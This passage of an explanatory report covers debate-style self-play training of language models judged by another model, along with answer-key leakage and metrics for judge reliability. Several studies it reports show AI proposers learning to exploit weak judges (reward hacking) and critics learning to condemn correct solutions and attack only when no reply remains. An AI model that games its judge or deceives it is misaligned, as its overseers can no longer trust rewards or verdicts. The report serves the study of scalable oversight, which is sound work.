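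Kenton and colleagues also instructed the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, while still rewarding it by the judge's verdict. Accuracy began much lower, but it rose during training to a peak similar to that of the ordinary runs, with and without a critic. The model learned to ignore the instruction, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win the judge's approval than hiding an error. With the weakened judge, they gave both players hostile instructions, and proposer accuracy still peaked at about the usual level, although the judge's verdicts were worse. Without a critic, the proposer recovered from its hostile instruction and then began exploiting the weakened judge, though more slowly than it had without the instruction. Kenton and colleagues think the exploitation was slower because the proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning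 to ignore the instruction, and its reward was already high by then. They call hostile instructions a mild test, since a model that follows an instruction to deceive may be easier to correct than one that learned to deceive in earlier training.

They also tried to strengthen the baseline in two ways without adding an opponent. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same question and rewarded the better one. In the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps. The proposer exploited the judge faster with paired solutions than with single ones, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made it decline faster. Adding just any structure to the baseline would therefore not have provided debate's advantage.

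### Better solutions and worse verdicts

A smaller team ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found a different pattern. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, on the harder questions (levels 4 and 5) of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. They compared answer-key reward and a judge-only baseline with two kinds of debate. In the two-turn version, the critic replied to the solution and the judge voted. In the four-turn version, the proposer answered the critique and the critic replied again before the vote.

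Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions, and cost about $2.50, so a run of 100 steps cost about $250. The team published one run of each method, so chance could account for some of the differences between them. They had also tuned the debate prompts more carefully than the baseline prompts.

Proposer accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate finished between the judge-only baseline and answer-key reward, as the team had predicted. When they repeated the comparison with Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the methods were no longer clearly separated. This judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, which left a critic little to add. This is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' earlier conclusion, reached without training any model, that a critic improves the judge's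 verdicts only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the four-turn debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms. It often agreed with the proposer in its first turn, then attacked in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct solutions as training went on, but the increase was slower. Proposer accuracy kept rising despite these changes.

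A little arithmetic explains how a proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct work. Suppose the judge accepts correct solutions at a rate a and wrong ones at a rate b, and that a share p of the model's attempts at a question are correct. The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. A correct solution beats that average by

a − [pa + (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a − b)

The training algorithm makes above-average solutions more likely, so it favours correct solutions whenever the judge accepts a larger share of them than of wrong ones, however small both shares are. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and half of the attempts are correct. Judge accuracy is 80%, and a correct solution scores 0.30 above average. Later, when the critic has become much harsher, the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Judge accuracy falls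 to 62.5%, but a correct solution still scores 0.125 above average, so the model keeps learning in the right direction, only more slowly.

In the judge-only baseline of Kenton and colleagues, verdicts went wrong in the opposite way. The proposer learned to get wrong solutions accepted, so their acceptance rate, b, rose towards the rate for correct solutions, a. When the two rates are equal, the reward no longer favours correct solutions. A harsh critic lowers both rates, but it does comparatively little harm if it lowers them by similar proportions and some difference remains. If it drove both rates to zero, the proposer would also have nothing to learn from.

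The smaller team thought a dishonest critic might be acceptable if solutions keep improving, but also that its exploitation of the judge might be their most important finding. They attributed the exploitation to the critic always speaking last and gaining only by defeating the solution, which gives it no reason to be honest. They expected the same behaviour from other models and on other questions. They suggested penalising critiques that the proposer can expose as baseless, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously, but did not know whether these fixes would last or whether subtler failures would follow.

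Kenton and colleagues think the choice of questions explains much of the difference from their own result. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH questions, and the smaller team had limited each turn to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues suspect was meant to weaken the model and leave it room to improve. Kenton and colleagues' own model had much to learn in both roles. They had also limited the length of critiques, because the critic won almost every debate in early runs without a limit. Both experiments therefore suggest that a critic tends to exploit a weak judge unless the rules restrain it.

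### Choosing the best of fifty solutions

Training runs are expensive, and they are hard to interpret because the proposer and the critic change together. Arcadia Alignment studied the same game without training. Its researchers generated many solutions and critiques, then calculated what would happen if each player were better at picking the ones that succeed with the judge. Picking the best of several attempts, known as best-of-N, roughly imitates training because both make high-scoring outputs more likely.

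For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In the version with a third turn, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of about 52,500 responses per question, at a cost of about $500. The judge, the open model Qwen3.6-35B, answered only "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct. The proposer's score was the probability the judge gave "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

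Suppose a player draws n of its N candidates at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one that scores highest with the judge. The probability that it ends up with the candidate of rank r, where N is the highest-scoring, is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the probability that no draw outranks this candidate, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions and n = 1, each solution has a 2% chance of being selected. With n = 10, the highest-scoring solution is selected 18% of the time, and one of the ten highest-scoring is selected 89% of the time. Raising n therefore has the effect of more training, and the researchers can vary it without generating new solutions.

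They apply the formula to the critic first, with the ranking reversed because the critic wants low scores. This gives each solution an expected score against a critic of a chosen strength. They then apply the formula to the proposer, using those scores. Finally, they use the answer key to identify the correct solutions and add up their probabilities, which gives the proposer's accuracy.

Suppose there are four solutions, two right and two wrong. Without a critic, the judge gives its highest score to a wrong one and its next two scores to the right ones. A proposer that chooses at random is right half the time. With n = 10, it nearly always picks the top solution, and its accuracy falls to about 6%. Now suppose a critique exposes the flaw in the top solution and moves it to third place. With the same n = 10, the proposer is right 99.9% of the time. Stronger selection makes accuracy depend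 more on which solution the judge ranks first, so a critique that changes the top solution can have a large effect.

The main experiment used 28 automatically scored questions from three collections. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems, miniF2F-Lean requires formal proofs that a computer can check, and ARC-AGI-1 contains puzzles in which the solver infers a rule that transforms coloured grids. The researchers used the key to pick questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. They later repeated the test on 30 randomly chosen questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and found the same general trends.

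Without a critic, stronger selection raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles, but on the programming problems it raised the proposer's score with the judge while accuracy fell, much as in the baseline of Kenton and colleagues. Adding a critic lowered the proposer's scores and raised its accuracy on the programming problems and the proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles, but reduced it on the proofs.

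Longer debates also use more text, so the researchers let a proposer without a critic use as much text for thinking as the longest debate had used. It became more accurate in all three collections. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs.

Making the critic stronger, by moving from a random critique to the best of ten, left proposer accuracy practically unchanged in all three collections. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the questions, solutions and critiques, and found that even the small apparent gains on programming problems with a rebuttal could have come from chance. They call this a null result on self-play, but add that they could have missed a small effect, because stronger selection bases the estimate on fewer critiques and so makes it noisier.

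The results behind this average varied by programming problem. On five of the ten, a stronger critic helped, and the researchers found that the better critiques contained a counterexample, a specific input on which the program fails. On another problem, no critique gave a working counterexample, and a stronger critic made the proposer less accurate.

One of these counterexamples succeeded despite containing an error. The problem asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network with several arms, starting from the centre. The proposer guessed a formula from the single worked example in the question. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on two arms of length one, calculated 6 moves, and found that the formula also gives 6. The judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic tested the same case, calculated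 4 moves, and declared the formula refuted. The judge's score fell to zero. The correct value is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first end and on average four more to reach the other. The solution was wrong, so the judge's verdict counts as a success when scored against the key, even though the critic persuaded the judge with a wrong number.

### Whether the critic needs training

Self-play is meant to keep the critic as strong as the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's result suggests that an ordinary critic with good instructions may be enough, but Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic along with the proposer is essential. They based this on early experiments that used an existing model as the critic without training it, which did about as well as the judge-only baseline or worse. They give no figures for these runs.

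The difference in method may account for much of the disagreement. Best-of-N can only choose among solutions that the model would already write, and it treats each question separately. Training can make a rare behaviour common across all questions, as it did with the imitated remarks in almost all of the baseline's solutions. A critic that is not being trained may be unable to counter such a trick however often it appears, whereas a critic in training is rewarded for learning to counter it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect tricks that work across questions. In its main experiment, the judge also answered with a single word and the debaters had no private reasoning. Without private reasoning, the critic often listed several false flaws before it found a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. When the researchers let the judge reason on the programming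 problems, the conclusions about the critic did not change.

A follow-up analysis of the same debates gives another reason to doubt that competition between the debaters is what improves accuracy. Given ten critiques of a solution, the researchers can keep the most damaging one, as an adversary would, or average the judge's score over all ten, which makes the score more reliable without favouring either side. Averaging raised proposer accuracy a great deal, while selecting the most damaging critique made little difference except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Similarly, in the earlier pixel game with digits and clothing, averaging over random moves was enough to get most of the gain over a lone judge.

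Kenton and colleagues collected eight votes on each critique, which averages out the judge's inconsistency, but the judgement of each solution still depends on the one critique it happened to receive. If averaging is what matters, a developer might do as well by collecting several critiques from a frozen model instead of training a critic that learns to exploit the judge. None of these experiments has tested this in a full training run. So far, the strongest evidence for training a critic is that it kept accuracy from falling in four long runs, but the best evidence that it doesn't help comes from experiments with a much weaker form of optimisation.

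### Comparing reward with accuracy

In all three experiments, the researchers could set the proposer's success with the judge beside its accuracy. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the middle column of this table:

| Experiment | Success with the judge | Proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, judge only | Rises throughout | Peaks, then falls |
| Kenton and colleagues, debate | Rises less | Rises, then levels off |
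| Qwen3-30B, four-turn debate, Llama judge | Judge rejects more correct solutions | Keeps rising |
| Arcadia Alignment, programming, stronger selection without a critic | Rises | Falls |
| Arcadia Alignment, grid puzzles, stronger selection without a critic | Rises | Rises by about 20 points |
| Arcadia Alignment, programming and proofs, critic added | Falls | Rises |
| Arcadia Alignment, proofs, rebuttal added | Rises | Falls |

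Success with the judge and accuracy sometimes moved together and sometimes in opposite directions, so a rising reward did not reliably mean better answers. Arcadia Alignment's two tests of stronger selection without a critic used the same proposer, judge and calculation, and differed only in the kind of question. A developer could have trusted the judge's scores on the grid puzzles, but on the programming problems, selecting by those scores favoured wrong programs.

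## What label-free means and how an answer key still gets in

All three 2026 groups computed the reward without the answer key, so their rewards were label-free. Their methods as a whole may not have been, because researchers can look at the key when they write the prompts, set the rules of the game, pick the questions and decide which version of the model to keep.

We can test whether a method is label-free by replacing every reference answer with a random answer of the same kind, then rerunning the whole project, including every decision the researchers made, with nothing else changed. For example, the typing problem whose answer is 704 might now have the answer 31. If the final model is identical to the original, the method is label-free in the full sense. Any difference means that information from the key reached the model somewhere.

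Swapping the answer key separates a model that used it from one that reached the right answers without it. Checking how often the model agrees with the key does not. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so a model that improves at mathematics will agree with the key more often even if nobody on the project has opened it.

A narrow version of the test reruns only the training program, with its settings fixed. The debate runs of Kenton and colleagues would pass, because a random answer key would bring the logged accuracy near zero but produce the same weights. The full version also covers the people who read the log and decided what to run next. It is mostly a thought experiment, since researchers cannot unlearn the results that guided them, but it can be applied to one decision at a time by asking what they would have done if the log had shown only noise.

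The test covers only one project and its own answer key. Swapping that key would not undo any earlier exposure to answers. The companies that built the starting models may have trained them on other questions with known answers. The MATH problems are also public, so Qwen3-30B may have seen some of them, with solutions, before the project began.

### Five places where the key can act

An answer key can affect a project through the reward, the judge's training, the construction of the questions, the researchers' choices and the final scoring. Scoring a finished model cannot change it, so a project that uses the key only for final scoring counts as label-free. The table below has no column for scoring because every experiment in it scored its results against a key. The 2026 pixel game comes from *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*.

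| Experiment | Reward | Judge's training | Construction of the questions | Researchers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 digit game | No | Yes | Yes, marks one debater as honest | None reported |
| *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* | No | Yes, before play or after every game | Yes, in the harder collections | Dropped one kind of judge |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | No | Yes, during the run | Yes, right answer against a plausible wrong one | Decided whether to start training |
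| Arnesen and colleagues | No | Indirectly, through human verdicts | Yes, right answer against best distractor | Chose by win rate, without the key |
| Kenton and colleagues, debate | No | No | No | Rules, variants and the best training step |
| Qwen3-30B runs | No | No | No | Prompts |
| Arcadia Alignment | No | No | Yes, kept questions by measured accuracy | None reported |
| Kenton and colleagues, label-trained critic | Yes | No | No | None reported |
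| Answer-key reward | Yes | No judge | No | Best training step |

Elasky and colleagues trained no model, so the test does not apply to them.

The older experiments used the key mainly to prepare the judge and the pairs of answers. The 2026 training runs used it for neither. The key could still influence those runs in the way shown in the last column, which is also the hardest to see from outside, because papers give more detail about the runs their authors kept than about the ones they abandoned.

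### Choices made by looking at accuracy

Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words after accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit, and all their published debate results come from capped runs.

Kenton and colleagues might have added the cap even if the key had been random. They could see without a key that the critiques grew much longer and that the critic won on almost every question. A proposer that loses nearly every debate learns very little, which is reason enough to intervene. But the critic's success alone does not show that it is harmful. In the Qwen3-30B runs, the judge also rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer kept improving. A developer who restrained every critic that won too often might restrain one whose pressure was useful. Kenton and colleagues learned that their critic was ruining the training only from the falling accuracy.

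They also needed the key to report that caps of up to 150 words are effective. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but they counted the cap as a success because the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. They pooled the runs from all three caps instead of picking the cap with the highest accuracy, which kept the key out of that decision.

Other decisions depended on accuracy more plainly. Kenton and colleagues gave up debates that could end in a draw, the untrained critic and, with the ordinary judge, the rebuttal, after preliminary runs showed no benefit from any of them. Each of these decisions shaped the game in which the final model trained. (The paired solutions and numbered steps that they also abandoned were attempts to improve the baseline, so dropping them had no effect on the debate model.)

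An answer key can also get in through the choice of training step. A run produces a series of slightly different models, and someone has to choose which one to report. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out questions during training, smoothed it over a window of three measurements, and chose the step where the lower end of the estimate was highest. The peak accuracies of 72.63% for the baseline and 74.74% for debate come from models chosen this way.

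A developer without an answer key could not have found the baseline's best model, because the reward was still rising when accuracy began to fall. With debate, the developer could stop almost anywhere on the plateau and get a similar model. Comparing the two methods at their peaks therefore favors the baseline. If training followed the same course on a task without a key, the gap between the models developers ended up with would be wider than two points.

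Peak-picking also has an effect that favours debate. The same answers were used to find the best window and to score it, so part of each reported peak is luck. The published intervals imply that a single run's accuracy in one window is uncertain by roughly one percentage point. If a run has truly levelled off, the best of ten independent windows will read about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of three about 0.8 points too high. Debate has a long plateau and the baseline a short peak. If debate has ten such windows and the baseline three, luck would account for 0.7 of the 2.11 points between them. The true figure is probably smaller, since windows that share questions are not independent. A third set of questions, used only to score the chosen step, would remove the problem, but Kenton and colleagues split theirs into two sets.

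### Tuning prompts, picking questions

The team that trained Qwen3-30B used the answer key before training started. They ran debates with the untrained models and rewrote the debaters' and judge's prompts until the exchanges looked sensible and the proposer's reward correlated highly with its accuracy. The reward formula contains no reference answers, but it includes the judge's prompt, which the team had revised using reference answers.

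The same team distinguishes design choices that set the starting point of training, such as the debaters' prompts, from those that apply throughout, such as the order of turns and the judge's criteria. They suspect that the starting point matters less as training gets longer. This fits the results of Kenton and colleagues, whose proposer learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers and whose critic ended up behaving the same way whether it was told to be honest or to attack. The judge's prompt doesn't lose its influence in this way, because a frozen judge reads the same instructions at every step. If researchers tune both kinds of prompt against the key, the key's influence will probably last longer through the judge's prompt.

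In 2023, Radhakrishnan used the answer key to help decide whether to train. Before starting reinforcement learning, he set some conditions that untrained models had to meet. One was that picking the most convincing of several arguments should raise a debater's Elo rating, which can be checked by counting wins. Another was that a judge who read the arguments should be more accurate than one who saw only the question and the two answers, and checking this requires the correct answers. Training went ahead after both results came out roughly as hoped.

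Arcadia Alignment used the key to choose which questions to study, and its filter in effect kept those with one to four right answers in eight attempts. This filtering cannot help the proposer pick a right solution over a wrong one within a question, but it makes the average effect of debate look larger than it would on an unfiltered collection. No critic can change the proposer's accuracy on a question whose fifty solutions are all right or all wrong. If 30% of the questions in a collection have a mixture, and debate adds 20 points on those, it adds 6 points on the whole collection. The group's second test, on 30 randomly chosen questions, has the same bias, because the researchers again drew only from questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

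### Choosing by win rate instead

Arnesen and colleagues made comparable decisions without the key. To decide how to turn the judge's confidence into a reward, they trained a round of debaters on each of four formulas and had them debate each other. Debaters trained on the logarithm of the confidence won 41% of their debates against those trained on the confidence itself, and those trained on its logit won 42%, so the team used the confidence itself. They lowered the learning rate for the second round of training because the resulting model won more often head to head. For consultancy, they ran a similar search by win rate and found that a lower learning rate did not help. They would have chosen the same settings with a random key, provided the debaters argued over the same pairs of answers.

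A win rate can only compare two players of the same game. A developer can't use it to decide whether a game with 100-word critiques is better than one with no limit, because under either set of rules one side gains what the other loses. Choosing the critique cap, the number of turns or the wording of the judge's instructions requires a measure from outside the game, and in the experiments so far that measure has usually been accuracy against an answer key.

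### How much information a choice carries

Suppose researchers train k versions of a model without the answer key, score them all against it, and keep the best. The key affects the outcome only through which version they keep, and that choice carries at most log₂(k) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The limit is 1 bit for two versions, 3 bits for eight, and about 6.6 bits for a hundred saved checkpoints.

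If the versions M₁, …, M_k do not depend on the key and the researchers keep M_S, then only the index S depends on the key. Its entropy H(S), which measures the information it carries, is at most log₂(k). The limits for successive choices add because the numbers of options multiply. A project that makes four yes-or-no decisions about the rules and then picks one of a hundred training steps therefore gets at most 4 + 6.6 = 10.6 bits from the key.

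The answer to a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it holds log₂(1000), or about 10 bits. The answer key gave the whole project in this example about that much information. Rewarding a model for matching the key on a thousand such questions could pass on up to 10,000 bits. The older experiments lie in between. Radhakrishnan's 1,586 training questions had two options each, so their correct choices hold at most 1,586 bits, and the judge trained on only some of them. Arnesen and colleagues reduced four options to two on 1,252 training questions by keeping the right answer and one distractor, which gives away about one bit per question.

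So a model selected by accuracy cannot have memorised the key, and its skill must have come from elsewhere. But the bound does not limit how much selection can raise accuracy. If two runs use different rules, and one settles at 75% accuracy while the other collapses to 40%, a developer who picks between them blindly gets 57.5% on average. A developer who knows which is better gets 75%, so one bit adds 17.5 points. Had the runs ended at 75% and 74%, the same bit would have added half a point. Nearly all the difference between the stable run and the collapsed one came from thousands of debates that never used the key, which served only to identify the run to keep.

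The bound of log₂(k) also assumes a fixed list of options. A researcher rewriting prompts has no such list, because they see how one version did before inventing the next. The number of right answers on n questions has n + 1 possible values, so scoring t versions reveals at most t × log₂(n + 1) bits, whatever the researcher then does with the scores. For twenty prompts scored on 200 questions, this is 20 × 7.65, or about 153 bits, which is still far less than the key contains. The count rises quickly, though, if the researcher also reads individual debates alongside the correct answers, which is the natural way to find out how a judge was fooled.

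### Whether the choices carry over

The leak hardly matters if a choice made with an answer key on mathematics also suits tasks that have no key. A developer could then use a few bits of information from the key once, fix the rules, and apply them everywhere. But if the best choice differs from task to task, the developer needs new information for each task, and the tasks that matter have no key to provide it.

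The evidence on this is mixed, but for most choices it is discouraging. Adding a rebuttal helped on two of the three kinds of question Arcadia Alignment tested and hurt on the third. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, it helped only with the weakened judge. Results also depend on which models are paired. An early version of the blog post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports on five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, tested on code and logic problems without any training. In three of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Claude Opus 4.5, debate produced better reward labels than consultancy, by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. In the other two pairings, debate made almost no difference.

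Before training, a developer could check whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising right answers, the condition that Elasky and colleagues identified. But this check involves scoring both on questions with known answers. On a task without an answer key, the developer would have to assume that the ranking measured on other tasks still holds.

Restraining the critic may be the exception. Two teams with different models, judges and questions both saw critics exploit a weak judge, and Kenton and colleagues got similar results with three different word caps. Other tasks may well need a cap too, though probably one of a different length, since a critic may be able to name an error in a competition solution in fewer than 150 words but need far more to explain what is wrong with a research plan. Kenton and colleagues accept that their caps can keep a critic from explaining a subtle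 error properly.

### A critic trained on the key

Kenton and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the answer key did enter the reward. In their main runs the critic stopped improving early, and they wanted to know whether the model could do better. They used a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash as the proposer, which wrote the solutions, and trained only the critic, with two different rewards.

In one version, the critic judged whether the solution was correct and earned a reward when its verdict matched the key. The frozen judge played no part. In the other version, the critic had to persuade the frozen judge and earned a reward when the judge's verdict matched the key, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

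The persuading critic's reward differs from the ordinary one in only two of four cases. The table simplifies the verdict to a single vote:

| Solution | Judge's verdict | Ordinary critic earns | Label-trained persuader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | Rejects | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Accepts | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 1 | 1 |

When the solution is wrong, the two critics receive the same reward. The answer key makes a difference only when the solution is right, in which case it reverses the reward.

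In the replacement test, almost no solution would match its random reference answer, so the program would count nearly every solution as wrong. The persuading critic would then be rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, just as an ordinary critic is. Standard debate training therefore rewards its critic as if every solution were wrong. This is why it needs no answer key, and also why its critic gains from attacking correct solutions. The critic that worked as a judge would do no better under a random key, because it would learn to call every solution wrong.

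With the real key, the critic acting as a judge learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, including on held-out questions, so the model had the ability a good critic needs. The persuading critic also improved, but slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the frozen judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its first opinion too rarely.

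This counts against one explanation of why debate levelled off below the answer-key ceiling, that the critic lacked correct labels to learn from. A critic that had the labels, and could learn to use them, still struggled to persuade the judge. The evidence is limited because the two rewards are not directly comparable with each other or with those of the main runs, and the researchers did not study the transcripts in detail. Still, it suggests that adding the key to the critic's reward would have gained little unless the judge also changed.

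### Reasons to keep the key out of the reward

Researchers withhold the key from the reward, even though it influences these projects in other ways, partly for the realism that Kenton and colleagues wanted. An experiment that let even part of the key into the reward could not show what happens on a task that has no key.

Keeping the answer key out of the reward also lets researchers use it to check the reward. If the key sets the reward, then reward and accuracy on the training questions are the same number, so accuracy can't reveal a fault in the reward. A judge's reward can differ from accuracy, so comparing them can reveal a fault. *When does debate help a weak judge?* defends starting with code and logic because on vaguer tasks "we cannot tell whether the reward labels are right". The check is weaker once researchers have used the same answers to choose a training step, as the arithmetic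 of lucky windows shows. But that choice uses only a few bits of information from the answers, so it weakens the check much less than using thousands of bits as reward would.

Keys also contain mistakes. A later version of the same post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports abandoning several question sets, partly because their machine-generated correctness labels were often wrong. When the key determines the reward, a wrong reference answer rewards the model for a wrong solution and penalises the right one. If researchers use the key only for scoring, the same mistake lowers the measured accuracy of a good model but does not teach it anything false. It could still mislead them when they choose between versions of the model, but only if the mistakes favour one version over another.

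Another reason to keep answer keys out of the reward is to reduce overfitting. A model can memorise the reference answer to each question, which may be part of why Kenton and colleagues saw a larger gap between training and held-out reward with answer-key reward. They say they do not yet understand the gap and are still investigating it.

The team behind the Qwen3-30B runs makes a related point about forecasting, where the answer key records whether the predicted events happened. A model trained on those outcomes can overfit to them. The team argues that this worry does not arise in the same way if the outcomes are used only to evaluate the model.

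Suppose a training set contains a hundred events that each had a 70% chance of happening, and about seventy of them happened. The best possible forecast for each event was 70%. If error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, that forecast has an average error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A model that overfits by memorising the outcomes answers 100% for the events that happened and 0% for the rest, so its error on the training questions is zero. If it then answers 100% for every new event of the same kind, it is wrong about 30% of the time, and its average error is 0.30. Reward computed from the training outcomes would have been higher for the memorising model than for the well-calibrated one. Researchers who used outcomes only to score forecasts of new events would have ranked the two correctly.

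## How an answer key measures drift towards falsehood

A developer with an answer key can measure the proposer's accuracy and subtract it from the rate at which the judge accepts the proposer's answers. The difference, called the judge-truth gap, grows when the proposer gets better at convincing the judge without getting better at the task.

### The gap and its ceiling

As before, let p be the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, and let a and b be the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. Then

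acceptance rate = pa + (1 − p)b

Subtracting the accuracy, p, gives the gap:

gap = pa + (1 − p)b − p = (1 − p)b − p(1 − a)

The gap is the share of answers that the judge wrongly accepts minus the share that it wrongly rejects, so the two kinds of mistake can cancel out. If a judge reads 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, its acceptance rate is 70%, the same as the proposer's accuracy. The gap is therefore zero, although 20 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

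Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of a judge's error depends on the model's true accuracy. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. A weak model therefore gets an inflated score from an imperfect judge even before training.

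The gap also has a ceiling of 1 − p, which it reaches when the judge accepts everything (a = b = 1). A proposer that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 percentage points, but one that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 10. A judge that rejects everything produces a gap of −p. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses the ceiling to explain why training against a judge is most dangerous when a model is working at the limit of its ability and is often wrong.

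### What the acceptance rate leaves open

Without a key, a developer knows the acceptance rate but not p, a or b, and many combinations of these produce the same rate:

| Proposer accuracy | Judge accepts correct answers | Judge accepts wrong answers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| 20% | 96.5% | 88.4% | 90% |

A 90% acceptance rate is compatible with any accuracy, because a judge that accepts nine in ten answers regardless of their content will give every proposer that rate.

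If the developer knows a and b, the formula can run backwards:

p = (acceptance rate − b) / (a − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. It still requires a key, because measuring a and b takes a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The corrected estimate is also more sensitive to measurement errors when the judge is poor. For the judge in the last row of the table, a − b is only 0.081, so an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate changes the estimated accuracy by about 12 points, from 20% to 32%.

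### Reward curves in self-play

In debate training, a plot of the model's average reward across both roles can hide even the acceptance rate. The proposer's and the critic's rewards add up to 1, so their average is always 0.5 and the line stays flat whether the answers are getting truer or falser. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, only the penalties could have moved such a line, since the program deducted reward for critiques over the word limit and replaced a player's whole reward with −1 when its private reasoning was not in the required format.

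Plotting the two roles' rewards separately gives the acceptance rate again, which is ambiguous because it depends on both the proposer's accuracy and the judge's. Suppose the proposer is right 70% of the time at first, and the judge accepts 75% of its correct answers and 25% of its wrong ones. The proposer's average reward is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60. Later the proposer is right only 50% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The average reward is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60. The proposer's accuracy has fallen by 20 percentage points, but neither player's average reward has changed.

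The judge-only baseline is slightly better in this respect, because its reward is the acceptance rate, which is free to move as the model changes. A developer who sees it rise steeply at least knows that the model has changed. In debate, both players can change a great deal while the proposer's reward stays the same, so Kenton and colleagues had to match players from different stages of training to find out whether they were still learning.

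### Correlation between verdicts and truth

The gap can be zero even when the judge makes many mistakes, so researchers also need to measure whether individual verdicts follow the truth. Judge accuracy, the obvious measure, can make a useless judge look better than it is. *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example in which 60.8% of the solutions were correct, so a judge that approved every solution would be right 60.8% of the time.

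Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares two yes-or-no classifications, here the judge's verdicts and the key. It uses four counts. TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the correct answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and TN the wrong answers it rejects. The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

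The result is 1 if every verdict agrees with the key, −1 if every verdict contradicts it, and 0 if the verdicts carry no information about correctness. (When a judge accepts everything, the formula divides zero by zero, and the convention is to count this as 0.)

Suppose the proposer answers 100 questions and gets 20 right, both before and after training. The judge accepts 19 of the 20 correct answers each time, but it accepts 52 of the 80 wrong ones before training and 72 afterwards:

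| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 19 | 19 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 52 | 72 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 28 | 8 |

Before training, the coefficient is

(19 × 28 − 52 × 1) / √(71 × 20 × 80 × 29) = 480 / 1,815 ≈ 0.26

After training, it is

(19 × 8 − 72 × 1) / √(91 × 20 × 80 × 9) = 80 / 1,145 ≈ 0.07

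The verdicts tracked the truth only weakly at first and barely at all by the end. Without an answer key, the developer would see only that the acceptance rate had risen from 71% to 91%, and might take this for progress.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in practice as a fall in this coefficient over training. They chose it partly because it falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. In the earlier example of a harsh critic, half of the answers are correct, and the judge's acceptance rate falls from 90% to 30% for correct answers and from 30% to 5% for incorrect ones. The coefficient drops from 0.61 to 0.33, and the judge-truth gap goes from +10 points to −32.5 points. The negative sign indicates that the critic, not the proposer, is misleading the judge.

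The coefficient also depends on how many of the answers are correct. It can be rewritten as

MCC = (a − b) × √[p(1 − p) / (R(1 − R))]

where R is the acceptance rate. If a judge always accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, its coefficient is 0.69 when the proposer is right 65% or 75% of the time, but 0.51 when the proposer is right 95% of the time. The range from 65% to 75% roughly covers the runs of Kenton and colleagues, so this effect probably had little influence on their curves. In a run that took a model from mediocre to nearly perfect, the coefficient could fall although the judge had not become any worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference a − b, known as Youden's J, does not have this problem, and a developer with a key can plot both.

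### An audit with a hidden key

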